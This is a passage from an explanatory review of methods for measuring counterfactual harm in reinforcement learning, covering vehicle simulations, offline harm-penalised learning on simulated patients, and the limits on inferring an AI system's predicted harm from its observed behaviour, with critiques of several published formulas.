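On the rover, however, the size version of the per-realisation limit did no better than the average from each state. The count version worked best for the rover and the size version for the truck, so a developer would not have known in advance which to use. Vaskov and colleagues attribute the truck's result to its default policy. Once a collision was unavoidable, the truck could avoid harm only by braking exactly as hard as possible, and the learned policy rarely did so because it chose its actions partly at random. No policy in either task reached zero harm.

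The choice of default also determines which crashes count as harmful. The truck's default never steered out of the way, so a crash that only steering could have prevented did not count as harmful. Some learned policies did avoid such crashes. The paper's "discovery rate", which measures how often a learned policy avoids a violation that the default doesn't, was 1–3% for the rover and 6–9% for the truck. With a better default, some of the truck's crashes that were classed as harmless would have counted as harmful.

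### Harm counted one step at a time

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026, presents a method that learns from existing records, so it does not need a simulator that can rewind to an earlier step. In the paper's opening example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 30 but leaves half the patients worse off at each step than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

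The paper's formal definition combines the two ideas of harm. Of two actions, only the one that is better on average can count as harmful, and it harms an individual who would have done better with the other. The harm rate measures how often such losses occur, and the harm value also takes their size into account.

The definition therefore counts harm only from the action that is better on average, even if the other action hurts many people. At the second step, surgery has a total outcome of 12 and medication 11, so surgery is better on average, and the two patients who do worse with it count as harmed. At least one other patient must do worse with medication than with surgery, or surgery could not have the higher total. But giving that patient medication does not count as harm, because medication is worse on average.

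Elsewhere the paper orders actions by severity or cost, and its algorithm compares every action with a fixed reference action, whichever is better on average. The algorithm therefore works more like the harm-penalised agent that Richens and colleagues proposed. It has two stages:

1. **Estimate the harm.** For each state and action, estimate the mean and spread of the outcome. Assume a correlation between a person's two potential outcomes, calculate the harm rate, and subtract β times that rate from each recorded outcome. The penalty β plays the part of harm aversion.
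2. **Learn a policy from the adjusted outcomes.** Estimate the long-run value of each action in each state as the adjusted outcome now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Repeat until the estimates settle, then choose the action with the highest value in each state.

Both the harm rate and the harm value compare only the outcomes of the current step. Suppose surgery lowers a patient's well-being by 2 units this month, then raises it by 1 unit in each of the next six months. The method records a harm of 2 in the first month, although she ends up 4 units ahead. Conversely, a painkiller that helps today and causes dependence tomorrow counts as harmless on the first day. From then on, the method compares actions for a patient who is already dependent, so it never counts the dependence as a harm caused by the first dose. The method's second stage does include later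 outcomes, but as ordinary outcomes rather than harm.

Vaskov and colleagues handle delayed effects better because they let the default policy keep running and compare what follows. Li and colleagues also allow the reference to be a policy rather than a fixed action, but they still compare the two policies' actions one state at a time.

### What the guarantee covers

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy's total score, including the penalty for harm, can fall below the best possible score. If γ is the *discount factor*, so that an outcome t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, the limit is the sum of three errors:

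- **Error in the estimated harm**, which the limit multiplies by 1/(1 − γ)².
- **Sampling error**, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, n, and grows with 1/(1 − γ)³.
- **Error from stopping early**, which shrinks in proportion to γᴷ after K rounds of learning.

The experiments use γ = 0.9, which makes the first multiplier 100 and the second 1,000. Looking further ahead therefore makes small errors much more costly. (The first error should also grow with β, because the method multiplies the estimated harm by β. The published formula leaves this out.)

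More records reduce the first error only if the analyst has assumed the right correlation between potential outcomes. Otherwise, the estimates converge to the wrong harm rate. A second theorem shows that the learned policy does about as much harm as the best policy if, in most states, the best action is clearly better than the others. But the best policy may itself do a lot of harm if β is small.

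### Simulated patients

In the simpler of two simulations, 1,000 individuals each faced 20 choices between two actions. Over 100 repetitions, the average results were:

| Penalty β | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

A small penalty cut harm by 44% and lowered the outcome by less than 2%. (The paper's main figure labels this result β = 0.5, but the numbers match the row for β = 0.1.) Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the outcome by over 40% without reducing harm any further. That left the outcome well below the 1.548 from choosing actions at random. In the more complicated simulation, the penalty cut harm by about 60% and the outcome by 10%.

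These simulations do not test cases where the two definitions of harm give different results. Each person gets the same noise under both actions, so the noise has a correlation of 1. In the simpler simulation, the second action changes the outcome by exactly −0.6 times the state, so in a given state it is worse for everyone or for no one. Per-realisation harm in that state therefore equals expectation-based harm, and an analyst could calculate it from the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). A policy that ignored harm would choose a harmful action only by mistake or to improve later outcomes.

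Li and colleagues also applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations. Ignoring harm gave an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With β = 3, the harm rate fell to 12–13% and the average outcome to 5.3–5.7, depending on the assumed correlation. With β = 7, the harm rate was 7–8% and the average outcome about 5. The treatments in the original records did worse on both measures, with an average outcome of 3.3 and a harm rate of 38%.

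The analysis used correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, as the paper recommends. But for each policy that ignores harm, including the one with the 27% rate, it reports an identical harm rate at all three. The paper's formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation, so these figures cannot show how sensitive the results are to the correlation.

### The harm that a system's own model predicts

Outsiders may want to know how much harm an AI system expects from its decisions, in the sense of what its internal model of the world would predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calls this quantity the *counterfactual harm gap*. For a decision and a default, where Y is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, it is

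E[max(0, Y(default) − Y(decision))]

Because the max is inside the average, outcomes are compared in each possible case before the results are averaged. This gives the per-realisation harm calculated with the probabilities in the system's model, which may be wrong about the world.

The paper assumes that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where it trained. Outsiders can then estimate those predictions from observed outcomes. Let p be the rate of good results with the decision and q the rate with the default. The published theorem places the harm between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). This can't be right, because a default that succeeds 90% of the time causes no harm compared with itself, but the formula gives a lower limit of 80%.

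The published formula is the range for a different quantity, the probability of a good result under both options. The paper's proof correctly reduces harm to the probability of a good result under the default and a bad one under the decision. The range for that is the one that a drug trial gives for the share of patients harmed:

max(0, q − p) ≤ predicted harm ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

If a system maximises the rate of good results and could have taken the default, the lower limit on the probability of harm is always zero, as Kallus found for groups that each get their better treatment. Watching such a system can therefore never prove that its model predicts harm from its decisions, but it can sometimes show that the predicted harm is small. If a decision succeeds 99% of the time, it does harm at most 1% of the time.

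The paper's medical AI example shows how wide the range can be. Five types of patient are equally common. The new treatment works for three types and the default works for two, one of which would do well only on the default. The system's model so predicts a harm of 20%, but an outsider who knows only the success rates can say only that the harm is between 0 and 40%. Recording each patient's blood pressure narrows the range to between 0 and 20%.

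In a new environment, outsiders know even less. Suppose that doctors also start giving a drug that holds every patient's blood pressure at one level. The paper describes two internal models that make the same predictions about everything observed so far but different predictions about what happens next. Under one, the new treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the default 20%. Under the other, the rates are 40% and 80%. The new treatment harms nobody in the first model and 60% of patients in the second. Outsiders could not tell from any record of the old environment which model the system has.

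### When nobody can replay the noise

Vaskov and colleagues could compare two futures under the same noise because their simulator recorded every random number it used. Although the trained vehicle could drive on a real road without such a record, its developers would need one to find out whether the vehicle did harm there, since they cannot replay the drive through the bend to see whether braking would have worked.

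Evidence left after an event can reveal part of the noise. Skid marks may show how slippery the road was, and someone can measure the trailer. The method infers which noise is consistent with what happened, but its formula then averages the default's results over that noise *before* comparing them with the learned policy's. Suppose that a vehicle went 0.5 metres past a wall, and that braking, the default, was equally likely to have stopped it exactly at the wall or 1 metre past it. Comparing the outcomes in each case first gives a harm of 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other, which averages 0.25. The formula instead compares the vehicle's 0.5 metres with the 0.5-metre average for braking and finds no harm. The method therefore becomes partly expectation-based when the noise is hidden.

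Even with a perfect record, the measured harm depends on how the programmer wrote the simulator. Suppose a gust blows the vehicle off the track in half of all runs, whichever policy is driving. If the same random numbers produce the gust for both policies, replaying a crash with the default policy gives another crash, so the harm is zero. If the numbers that produce a gust for one policy produce none for the other, every crash of the learned policy counts as harm. Each policy crashes in half of its runs under both simulators, as with the bets on one coin or two, so no one could tell from test drives which simulator is right.

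For gusts, using the same random numbers in both futures seems more natural, because the weather does not depend on who is driving. The choice is harder once the futures diverge. A vehicle that brakes reaches the next corner later than one that doesn't, and meets different traffic there. The simulator can still reuse its tenth random number, but that number may now determine an event at a different place in each future.

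The other two methods avoid replaying noise, but they do not recover the missing information. Li and colleagues replace it with an assumed correlation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes nothing about it and derives a range for a single decision. The paper also warns that its bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters, such as when each action affects the next state. Even without feedback, the ranges would add up over a sequence. If each of 20 decisions has a 0 to 5% chance of causing harm, the expected number of harmful decisions is between zero and one.
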